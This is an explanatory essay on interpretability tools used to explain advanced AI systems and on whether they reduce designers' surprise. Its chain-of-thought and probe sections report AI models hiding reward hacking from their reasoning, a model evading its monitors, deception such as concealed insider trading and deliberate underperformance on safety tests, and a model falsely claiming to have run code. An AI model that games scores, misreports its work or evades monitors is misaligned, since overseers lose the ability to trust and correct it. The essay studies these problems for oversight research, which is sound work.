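# Using trusted narrow AI tools to explain advanced AI systems, and whether this reduces surprise

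## What is the proposal, and what counts as a surprise?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained system has learned and why it behaves as it does. Early researchers did most of this by hand, examining one small part of a system at a time. Today's systems are far too large for that, so several groups have proposed using simpler or more specialised AI tools. These tools would read what an advanced system writes, or the numbers inside it, and produce an explanation a person can follow. The motive is partly scientific curiosity and partly practical. Designers who knew why a system acts as it does might be able to predict what it will do, and would then be surprised less often.

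The *subject model* is the AI system under study, and the *explainer* is the tool or model that produces the explanation. A *narrow tool* is a system with only one task, which here is explaining another model.

### Why the code does not reveal the behaviour

Nearly every advanced AI system today is a neural network, a very long chain of arithmetic. In a language model, a program first turns a piece of text into lists of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the lists it receives by large tables of stored numbers, called *weights*, which are the same for every text. It then applies a few simple operations and passes the result to the next layer. The lists of numbers that each layer computes are called *activations*, and they change with the text. The last layer's output is used to give a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and the program picks one.

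Engineers write the layout of a network's layers and the rule for adjusting its weights, but they don't set the weights by hand. The weights start as random numbers, and during training a program repeatedly adjusts them to bring the output a little closer to the target. The same code would run a careful network or a reckless one, since only the weights differ, so reading it reveals the arithmetic but very little about which inputs lead to which behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

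Older AI programs followed rules that their programmers had written down. Boston University's *AI Research Seeks to Grow Trust between Humans and Computers* gives the example of face-recognition programs, which used rules about features such as skin colour or the shape of a nose. Anyone who wanted to know why the program had reached a conclusion could look up the rule. That isn't possible with a network that has learned from a million pictures, because it contains no list of written rules.

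In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compares training an AI system to growing a plant. The gardener chooses the water, sunlight and trellis, which roughly determine where the plant grows. But its exact shape is impossible to predict, and hard to explain even once it has grown.

### Three premises

The proposal to use AI tools as a remedy comes down to three claims:

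1. A tool can show why a system acts as it does.
2. People can trust the tool where they cannot trust the system.
3. Knowing why lets designers foresee what the system will do.

Amodei gives an example of what "showing why" would involve. When a language model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, researchers can trace one step inside the network from Dallas to Texas, and another from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Many other accounts of how a model might reach Austin would sound just as plausible, so the trace is useful only if it identifies the steps this network actually took.

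The link between understanding and foresight needs more argument than it usually gets. Amodei argues that researchers cannot meaningfully predict misbehaviour because they do not understand AI systems' internal mechanisms, and so they struggle to rule it out. At most, this shows that foresight requires understanding, but the proposal also needs understanding to produce at least a useful amount of foresight. Amodei himself lists several systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and cellular automata (grids of cells that change state by a fixed rule). A person can learn a cellular automaton's rule in a minute, but for some automata the only way to find out what the grid will look like after ten thousand steps is to run it.

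Designers can also predict what a system will do without understanding it, by running it on thousands of test inputs, counting what happens, and expecting more of the same. An explainer therefore has to improve on these predictions, and it is far from obvious that it will. Barez and colleagues treat it as an open question whether understanding how models work makes them safer.

### Where the idea came from

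In the earliest version of the proposal, the advanced system would explain itself. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, proposed that developers build general AI as a "tool", which works out options and shows them along with its reasoning, rather than as an "agent", which acts on them. A separate explainer appeared in 2017, when Boston University described an "interpreter" that Kate Saenko, Trevor Darrell and Zeynep Akata hoped to build. This second neural network would have access to the workings of the first and would explain the first network's choices in plain English as it made them.

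In 2019 Evan Hubinger described "microscope AI" in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Under this proposal, developers would train a network only to predict data, never let it act, and use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned about the world.

Two more plans followed in 2023. OpenAI had GPT-4 write and score short descriptions of every neuron in the older GPT-2, as a step towards automating AI alignment research. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed in *Provably safe systems* that an AI with full access to another AI's trained network would extract what the network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a specification humans control.

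The most recent version is "Scientist AI". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a design with no goals of its own that generates theories to explain data, attaches probabilities to its answers, and can double-check the actions of riskier systems. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced that a team under Bengio had produced a mathematical safety case for the design.

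These proposals aim to explain different things. Karnofsky and Bengio wanted a system that is safe to consult and that explains the world or its own recommendations. Olah's microscope examines a network to learn about its training data. Only Saenko's group, OpenAI, and Tegmark and Omohundro used one AI mainly to learn about another. A trusted tool for explaining advanced AI would combine this last aim with the safety that Karnofsky and Bengio wanted, but a system with no hidden goals may still be bad at interpreting a neural network.

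### What "trusted" can mean

Researchers have raised three objections to asking the subject model to explain its own behavior instead of using a separate tool. Saenko's group thought that making a network explain itself would make it slower and less efficient. Tegmark and Omohundro suspect that a model may need at least human-level general intelligence to turn all of its own black-box knowledge into code, in which case the method might arrive too late. Amodei's objection is more fundamental. Designers are looking for deceit, among other things, and he compares asking the model about it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may hold some information, but nobody should rely on it.

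The explainer has to be more trustworthy than the subject model, but people can mean quite different things when they call a tool "trusted".

One meaning of "trusted" is that the tool is simple enough to inspect. Tegmark and Omohundro give the clearest example. In their scheme, AI may write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. They point to an existing checker of only 300 lines, which a competent person can read. Hopgood, a professor of intelligent systems, made a related suggestion in evidence that the UK Parliament published in 2022. He would pair a network that finds fractures in X-rays with software that uses explicit medical concepts. The software would flag doubtful results and give a logical argument for the sound ones. Neither tool looks inside the network. Hopgood's software can establish that a diagnosis makes medical sense, but the network may have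 reached it for an entirely different reason.

"Trusted" can also mean that the tool has *passed tests with known answers*. Tegmark and Omohundro called for a library of such tests. In one example, a tester trains a network on the inputs and outputs of a known sorting algorithm, gives the tool only the network, and checks whether the tool recovers that algorithm or an equivalent one. A tool can pass such tests even if nobody understands how it works, which is useful because many explainers are themselves neural networks. But passing justifies trust only to the extent that new cases resemble the tests. Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* adds that checking models before release could help a good deal as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools.

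Finally, people may judge a tool *unable or unlikely to mislead*. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. It has no goal that misleading the driver would serve. Bengio and colleagues similarly define "trustworthy" as honest. An honest tool can still be inaccurate, and Karnofsky granted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. He was also thinking of software in which programmers can separate the calculation from the action and have the program summarise the calculation, whereas nobody can read the calculation in a trained network.

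The meanings can conflict. Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, so that the AI cannot easily get around it. A tool that capable will not fit into 300 readable lines, and the requirement is hard to reconcile with the hope that a weaker explainer will be enough. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a general model doing a narrow job. It was much harder to inspect than the GPT-2 neurons it described, so any trust its descriptions deserved had to come from their scores.

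### Measuring surprise

In ordinary speech a surprise is something nobody expected. Comparing designers who have a tool with designers who lack one takes a number. Suppose that before release the designers write down a probability *p* that the system will behave in a certain way. If it then does, their surprise is

surprise = −log₂(*p*) bits.

A behaviour predicted with 50% probability carries 1 bit of surprise when it occurs, one predicted at 25% carries 2 bits, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. A behaviour given about a one in a thousand chance carries about 10 bits. If a behaviour judged impossible occurs, the surprise is infinite, which is a good reason never to assign a probability of zero.

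The formula also covers behaviours that do not occur. If designers gave a fault a 30% probability and it never appeared, they had given its absence 70%, so their surprise is −log₂(0.7), or about half a bit. The measure would be useless if it left out these cases, because anyone could get a surprise score of zero by predicting that everything would happen.

Take ten possible behaviours, treat each as a separate yes-or-no forecast, and let exactly one of them occur:

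| Forecast beforehand | Bits for the one that occurs | Bits for the nine that do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for each | 5.64 | 0.26 | 5.9 |
| 30% for each | 1.74 | 4.63 | 6.4 |
| 50% for the right one, 5% for the others | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| 50% for a wrong one, 5% for the others | 4.32 | 1.59 | 5.9 |
| 10% for each | 3.32 | 1.37 | 4.7 |

Suppose the designers give each of ten faulty behaviours a 2% chance, and one of them occurs. Their total surprise is 5.9 bits. If a tool's output raises all ten estimates to 30%, the event itself is much less surprising, but the total rises slightly to 6.4 bits, because the designers have in effect forecast three faults and only one occurred. Had no fault occurred, the gap would be wider, with 5.1 bits for the raised estimates and 0.3 for the original ones. A tool that singles out the right behaviour reduces the total to 1.7 bits. One that singles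 out a wrong behaviour with the same confidence leaves the total at 5.9 bits, almost exactly what it would be without a tool.

Designers could arrive at the 10% row without any insight into the system, just by learning that about one in ten such worries comes true. That would still reduce their surprise from 5.9 bits to 4.7. A drop in surprise after people start using an explainer is therefore weak evidence that the explanations caused it, since general caution can produce some of the drop. The other 3 bits, from 4.7 to 1.7, come from identifying which behaviour to expect, which an explanation ought to help designers do.

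These totals depend on how the designers draw up their list of behaviours. Splitting one behaviour into two changes the total, so a comparison between tools is fair only if they use the same list. A behaviour that nobody thought of has no entry, and the designers can at most reserve some probability for "something else".

### Foresight and hindsight

That table applies only when the explanation comes before the behavior, but in Saenko's own example it comes afterwards. She imagines a self-driving car that stops on a bad road because its network cannot tell whether a dark patch is a pothole or a shadow, and an interpreter that reports this to the passenger and asks what to do. The interpreter would be useful, but it explains the stop only after it has happened. If the car's designers had put the chance of such a stop at 1%, their surprise was 6.6 bits, and a later explanation cannot reduce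 it. If a tool had shown before the car went on sale that the network confuses shadows with potholes, the designers could have raised their estimate for sunny roads lined with trees, and the stop would have surprised them far less.

An explanation given after the event can still help next time if it holds for new cases, but this is hard to judge from a single incident. The car may have stopped because of the shadow, glare, or a wet leaf on the camera. Each explanation fits, and each will sound convincing to someone who already knows that the car stopped. Only new cases can distinguish between them, and an explanation that fits the old cases well may do badly on new ones. OpenAI warned that even the high-scoring explanations in its own work might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they captured a correlation and left out the mechanism.

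A game that Olah's team used to measure its progress comes much closer to testing foresight. One researcher alters a network, for instance by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher must then work out what changed using only interpretability tools. The second researcher sees none of the network's errors, so a correct answer cannot be hindsight. The game is still easier in one respect than the designers' real task, because the player knows that somebody has changed something, whereas the designers of a new system do not know whether there is anything to find, and every false alarm wastes their effort.

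## What can a tool learn from a model's outputs alone?

The simplest explainers are *black-box tools*, which send inputs to the subject model, record its outputs, and build an explanation from them without looking inside the model. An outsider can use one on a system whose weights are secret, and it keeps working when engineers change the system's internal design. But many different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so the record may not be enough to identify the one the model uses.

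### Fitting a simple model to a complex one

A *surrogate model* is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, so that people can read the simple model instead. The best-known way of making one is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME explains one decision at a time. For example, it could explain why a spam filter gives the message "claim your prize today" a 95% chance of being spam.

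1. *Perturb the input.* The program makes thousands of copies of the message and deletes a random selection of words from each.
2. *Query the model.* It runs the filter on every copy and records the probability that comes back.
3. *Weight by closeness.* Copies that resemble the original count for more. Each copy's weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
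4. *Fit a linear model.* The program picks a few words and gives each a number, so that adding up the numbers for the words in a copy comes as close as possible to the filter's output on that copy.

"As close as possible" means that the program minimises the weighted sum of squared errors,

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the filter's output on copy z, g(z) is the linear model's output, and π(z) is the weight from step 3. The numbers attached to the words are the explanation. If the filter's output falls to 20% whenever "prize" is missing and barely moves without "today", then "prize" gets a large number and "today" gets one near zero. For pictures, the program greys out patches instead of deleting words.

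LIME can expose faults that ordinary testing misses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers also trained a second version on data with many such words removed. It scored lower than the original on newsgroup posts, at 88.6%, but higher on web pages about the same two subjects, at 69.0% compared with 57.3%. People with no training in machine learning, shown explanations from both versions, were good at predicting which would do better in the real world, even though the newsgroup test scores favoured the wrong one.

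A second experiment is less convincing. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then showed them the same pictures with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25. But nearly half had thought of snow before seeing the explanations, and everyone saw the pictures first without explanations, so a longer look at them may account for some of the change.

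LIME has limits even for a single decision. A linear model adds up the effects of separate words, so it fits badly if the filter reacts to "free" and "prize" only when they appear together. Deleting patches of a picture can't explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because every patch is sepia. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that choosing the copies at random also makes the explanation uncertain.

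A *decision tree* can describe the whole model instead of one decision. It is a flowchart of simple questions that ends in a prediction. Craven and Shavlik's 1990s paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, a program that fits such a tree to a neural network. TREPAN starts with the network's answers on its training examples and searches for the question that best separates them. At each new branch, it generates more inputs that would reach that branch and runs the network on them, so it considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. An ordinary tree-building program uses only the training examples that reach the branch, and there may be very few of these near the bottom of the tree.

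Craven and Shavlik scored their trees by *fidelity*, the share of test inputs on which the surrogate and the original model agree:

fidelity = (number of inputs where T(x) = f(x)) / (number of inputs tested)

where T is the tree and f the network. This is different from accuracy, which compares a model's answers with the truth. A surrogate with perfect fidelity repeats every mistake the network makes. On four tasks, including diagnosing heart disease and working out the party of a member of Congress from their votes, trees with at most 15 questions had fidelity between 85.7% and 95.9%. The networks were tiny by today's standards, with no more than 40 units between input and output.

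In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), Bastani, Kim and Bastani refined how the program invents new inputs and got higher fidelity than a standard tree-building method on every task they tried. They also proved that, with enough samples, their tree approaches the one the same procedure would build from unlimited data. This implies that the tree eventually becomes stable, but a stable tree of a fixed size may still differ from the model. In practice, the trees weren't very stable. Among ten trees extracted from a model of diabetes risk, using 20,000 samples per question, an average pair had the same question at only 67% of the corresponding places.

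### How high fidelity can hide a fault

Suppose a system receives 100,000 requests and does something dangerous on 100 of them, or 0.1%. A surrogate with 99% fidelity may disagree with the system on 1,000 requests, which could include all 100 dangerous ones. Even a surrogate with 99.9% fidelity could miss every dangerous case. Fidelity must exceed 99.9% to guarantee that the surrogate reproduces the dangerous behaviour at least once.

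The fidelity test may not contain the behaviour. If the designers compare the two models on 1,000 randomly chosen requests, they should expect one dangerous case and have a 37% chance of getting none.

TREPAN's method of growing a tree makes this worse. It expands the branch with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the branch. A branch that 0.1% of inputs reach can never score above 0.001, even if the tree is wrong about all of them. A branch that half of all inputs reach scores 0.005 when the tree is already 99% right there, so TREPAN works on it first. That is a sensible rule for raising average fidelity with a small tree, but it leaves rare behaviour until last, and the limit on the tree's size may mean that the program never gets to it.

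One remedy is to measure fidelity separately on the inputs that matter. *NN2Rules* (2022), which extracts lists of if-then rules from networks, reports fidelity both on the whole test set and on the cases the network gets wrong, since people often want explanations to understand mistakes. Designers could do the same for any behaviour they can recognise, but they need examples of it first, so its existence would no longer surprise them.

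### Must an explanation be wrong?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to the whole approach, arguing that explanations "must be wrong". If a readable surrogate matched the original model everywhere, people could simply use the surrogate instead. So where a complex model is worth having, any readable substitute must differ from it somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about a tenth of the original's decisions, and users don't know which tenth. Craven and Shavlik's results fit this argument, since their networks were more accurate than the extracted trees on all four tasks, by 1.4 to 3 percentage points.

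Her second argument is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs almost perfectly and still explain them wrongly. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate that uses race can imitate a program that uses only those two. Outsiders could not check whether COMPAS uses race because its workings are secret.

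The second argument is more serious for anyone trying to avoid surprises. *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (Elton, 2020) describes a network that Elton's group trained to find a particular vertebra in medical scans. A radiologist finds it by following the spine down to the last vertebra with ribs attached and taking the next one. Elton suspects that the network uses a cruder method, such as looking for a bright object just above the kidneys. The two methods agree on ordinary scans, so a surrogate based on ribs might have excellent fidelity. But if a patient's kidneys sat unusually low, the network would pick the wrong vertebra, and designers who believed the surrogate would wrongly expect it to pick the right one.

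Rudin recommends using a simple model from the start. She points out that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. This is good advice for data that fit neatly in a table, but not for advanced AI. Elton notes that even heavily compressed models for recognising images need at least 100,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody has written a short list of rules that lets a computer hold a conversation.

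Several philosophers have replied that a false explanation can still be useful. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that a surrogate works differently from the original model and sometimes disagrees with it, but argues that it can still give people significant understanding. He compares surrogates to the ideal gas law, which ignores the interactions between gas molecules. Leaving them out makes the law simple and shows that they hardly matter under ordinary conditions. LIME similarly treats a network as though it were adding up a few numbers. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also compares surrogates with scientific idealisations, but separates legitimate simplifications from deceptive ones. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) requires users to know where an explanation departs from the model.

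That last condition is the hard one to meet. Physicists know when the gas law fails and have a better equation for those cases, but designers who fit a surrogate to a large network usually don't know when the surrogate will fail. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) reaches a more modest conclusion than Fleisher's. It argues that these explanations can help people understand how a model's inputs and outputs are connected, but can establish only how the model might have reached a result, not how it actually did.

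The philosophers' reply succeeds when someone has tested a surrogate for a stated purpose, as with the choice between the two newsgroup classifiers. It is much less useful to designers who want to know whether a system will do something unexpected, because unexpected behaviour tends to occur where a simplification is inaccurate.

### Reading the chain of thought

A useful decision tree would be hard to fit to a language model that writes essays and runs programs. But many such models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and another language model can read this *chain of thought*. This explainer is usually smaller or older than the subject model. It receives the task, the chain of thought, the actions and the final answer, along with a question from the designers, such as whether the subject model tried to cheat. It returns a judgement and often the passage that supports it. People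 could do this too, but not for millions of conversations.

Monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought works well when the reasoning is informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o checked a more capable OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cases of two common kinds of cheating when it read the chain of thought, and 60% when it saw only the model's actions.

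The method depends on the chain of thought's *faithfulness*, the extent to which it states what produced the answer. The way a language model computes does not guarantee faithfulness. The chain of thought is itself part of the model's output, and it can leave out something that determined the answer, just as a person's explanation of a decision can.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured these omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged using it. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's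 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, so lack of space wasn't the reason. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

A 25% rate is bad if the explainer has to judge a single answer, but it may be good enough for foresight. Designers who want to know whether a model *ever* follows such hints need only one admission. If each case had an independent 25% chance of containing one, the chance of finding none in 20 cases would be 0.3%. Checking many cases helps less when a model systematically omits what it did. In another part of their study, Chen and colleagues trained a model in settings where it could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to do so almost every time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the exploit in under 2% of cases. At 2%, the same calculation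 gives a 67% chance of finding no admission in 20 cases.

Hints may also understate what a reader can learn, because a model can follow the professor's suggestion without any working and so has no need to write about it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tested hints that were harder to use in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When using a hint took several steps of calculation, the models almost always did those steps in the chain of thought, where a reader could see them. Reading the chain of thought is therefore better suited to detecting elaborate misbehaviour, which takes planning, than a quick lean towards a convenient answer.

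### Is the reasoning becoming harder to read?

A surrogate needs only a model that answers queries. An explainer that reads reasoning needs the subject model to keep writing its reasoning in a form others can follow, which the explainer's makers don't control. In mid-2025, a group that included several OpenAI researchers called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo.

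Researchers have since tried to measure how much a reader can learn from a model's chain of thought. They usually use the term *monitorability*, which refers to whether a reader can detect a particular behaviour. A chain of thought can leave out a lot and still include the fact the reader is looking for. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025) presents a set of monitorability tests. In these tests, reading the chain of thought worked considerably better than reading actions and answers alone, and the models tested were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer.

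In September 2026, OpenAI's model card for its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, described a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The card defines this decrease as the chain of thought containing less incriminating information about misbehaviour. Astra scored significantly below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths, so shorter outputs can't fully explain the decrease.

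OpenAI ran the tests under two conditions, which *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes from the card. The testers left the model's signals alone in one and gave it an incentive to evade the monitor in the other. OpenAI concluded from the second condition that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors, but noted that this finding rests largely on tests in which testers told the model to try. Across OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. So Astra may misbehave less often but give a reader less warning when it does. Designers would then face fewer potential surprises but could foresee a smaller share of them.

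Astra uses a *looped transformer*, which passes activations through the same layers several times so that the model can do more computation before it writes each word. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed more by the precedent than by the effect on Astra. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

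### Searching thousands of transcripts

A tool that checks each conversation for cheating can find only cheating. To find behaviour that nobody thought to ask about, designers also need to look across many conversations at once. An AI agent may produce hundreds of pages of messages, commands and results in a single task, and a test may involve thousands of tasks.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, released Docent, a tool for searching agent transcripts, in March 2025. A user loads a collection of transcripts and types a question in ordinary language, such as "where did the agent act strangely?" A language model reads every transcript and returns short descriptions of the matches, with links to the relevant passages. Docent then groups similar descriptions, so the user sees perhaps a dozen patterns instead of a thousand reports. The user can open the examples, refine the question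 and search again. The user can also edit a transcript and rerun the agent from that point. If the agent succeeds after the user removes a confusing error message, that is better evidence that the message caused the failure than anything in the summary.

In April 2025, Transluce used Docent to search more than a thousand conversations with OpenAI's o3, then unreleased, for surprising behaviour. The conversations were produced by human testers and *investigator agents*, language models that question another model by themselves. o3 repeatedly claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so, and sometimes defended the claim in detail when challenged. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues used language models to inspect logs from a project that ran agents 21,730 times. They found two behaviours that had not been apparent from the agents' scores. Some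 agents looked up the test online instead of solving the task, and some misused credit cards when booking flights.

Anyone can verify these discoveries by reading the passage in the transcript, but the faults a tool misses are much harder to count. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain a fault, and that a tool catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 1,089 transcripts, 90 of them correctly. Reading those is tedious but manageable, and far better than reading all 100,000. The other ten faulty transcripts are among the 98,911 that the tool passed as clean. If the designers checked a random 1,000 of these by hand, they would probably find no faults, and they could not tell whether the tool had missed ten or none.

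## How do tools find and label the meaningful parts of a model?

A tool that reads only transcripts cannot detect anything the subject model leaves out of them. *White-box tools* also read the model's activations, so they may pick up information that never appears in its writing. These activations consist of thousands of unlabelled numbers per layer for every word of text. Before a white-box tool can explain anything, it has to work out which numbers, or combinations of them, represent something a person would recognise.

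### Probes

The simplest white-box tool is a *linear probe*, a small classifier that reads one chosen property from the activations. Suppose designers want to know whether a request is harmful. The probe takes the activation *h* from one layer and computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *w* is a list of numbers as long as *h*. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, *b* shifts the total up or down, and the sigmoid turns it into a number between 0 and 1. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5, the total is 1 and p is 0.73, so the probe estimates a 73% chance that the request is harmful.

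To train the probe, engineers run the subject model on requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and store the activation for each. A program then adjusts *w* and *b* until p is high for the harmful requests and low for the others. The subject model's weights don't change. A finished probe takes almost no extra compute to run, because the model computes *h* anyway. Anyone can check the probe's arithmetic, but *w* may contain thousands of numbers, so this is a weaker inspection than reading a short program. In practice, people trust a probe because of its test results.

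Barez and colleagues trace the popularity of probes to studies, most of them from 2016 to 2019, that tested whether a layer's activations contained facts such as a word's grammatical category or the length of the sentence. The activations often did. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses, because an activation carries a great deal of information about the text and training will find any property that a weighted sum can recover. To find out whether the model uses the property, researchers have to change the activation along the direction *w* and see whether the output changes. A probe can also learn the wrong property. If the harmful requests in the training data are ruder than the harmless ones, the probe may learn to detect rudeness instead of harm.

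Some recent probes have nevertheless done well. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using simple examples, such as pairs of instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, including some where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, or 10,000 in every million, the probe detected between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged it too weak to serve as a robust defence.

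Combining probes with other tools can lower that number. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) pairs linear probes with separate models that read the conversation, and the complete system refused 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 conversations in a million. A probe alone might do worse. A low rate in testing also may not last in use. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) found that existing probe designs performed badly on inputs much longer than those in their training data.

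### Splitting activations into features

A probe can find only a property that somebody has chosen and labelled in advance. To discover properties they have not thought of, designers need a list of the model's *features*, which are the directions or units in its activations that represent something a person can name.

The obvious parts to label are a model's *neurons*. A neuron is a unit in one of the model's layers that outputs a single number for each *token* (a word or part of a word), and it "fires" when that number is large. But many neurons seem to be *polysemantic*, which means that they fire on several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The label "cats" would be wrong whenever this neuron fired on a car.

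The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more features than it has numbers to store them in. A small example shows how this could work. Take an activation of only two numbers, and three features whose directions are

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If A alone is present with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Multiplying it by each direction gives 2 for A and −1 for the other two. If the network sets negative results to zero, it recovers A exactly. If A and B are both present with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the same calculation gives about 0.5 for both A and B, half the correct value. So the network can store three features in two numbers with little error if the features rarely occur together. But neither number has a clear meaning by itself, since the first rises with A and falls with B and C.

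A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to undo this packing. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list:

f = ReLU(E · h + c), then ĥ = D · f + d

The first step turns the activation *h* into feature strengths *f*, one for each feature on the list, and ReLU replaces negative strengths with zero. The second step adds up the features' directions, which are the columns of *D*, in proportion to those strengths. This gives ĥ, an imitation of the original activation. Training adjusts *E*, *c*, *D* and *d* to make

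‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum of the strengths in f)

as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor imitation. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets how heavily. Nobody tells the program which features to look for. When Anthropic tried the method on a small language model, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

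Early evidence suggested that not every neuron was a mixture. *Sparse probes*, which are limited to a few neurons each, can locate single neurons that track a property well. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used them to find clear examples of both neurons with one meaning and features in superposition.

Sparse autoencoders then did poorly in a practical test. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared them with ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary probe, which reads the whole activation, was almost perfect even on kinds of request absent from its training data. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature failed to fit the training data at all. A probe with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team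 then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and controlling concepts in language models. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions this result along with the wider complaint that advanced interpretability methods often fail to beat simple data analysis.

These comparisons favour the probe when designers know what they are looking for and have labelled examples. They don't show whether sparse autoencoders are useful for finding the unexpected, where there is no probe to compare them with. But Barez and colleagues list several faults that would affect that use too. Some features never activate, and others duplicate each other. A second training run from a different random start can also produce a different list, so a worrying feature that designers notice in one list may be missing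 from the next.

### How GPT-4 labelled GPT-2's neurons

Whichever units a tool starts from, each one has to be labeled with what it stands for. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, too many for people to study one by one. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label them instead.

1. *Explain.* GPT-4 receives passages that make a neuron fire strongly, with the neuron's activation written beside each token on a scale from 0 to 10. It writes a short label, such as "birds".
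2. *Simulate.* GPT-4 then receives the label and some passages without activations. It predicts the activation for each token.
3. *Score.* A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A perfect match in pattern scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the real activations score about 0.

Suppose that the passage contains the words "a heron and biplane", the real activations are 0, 8, 1 and 9, and the label is "birds". The predictions might be 0, 10, 0 and 0. To get the correlation, subtract each list's average (4.5 for the real activations, 2.5 for the predictions), multiply the two lists entry by entry, and add up the products. This gives 35. Then divide by the square root of the two lists' sums of squared differences multiplied together:

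r = 35 / √(65 × 75) = 0.50

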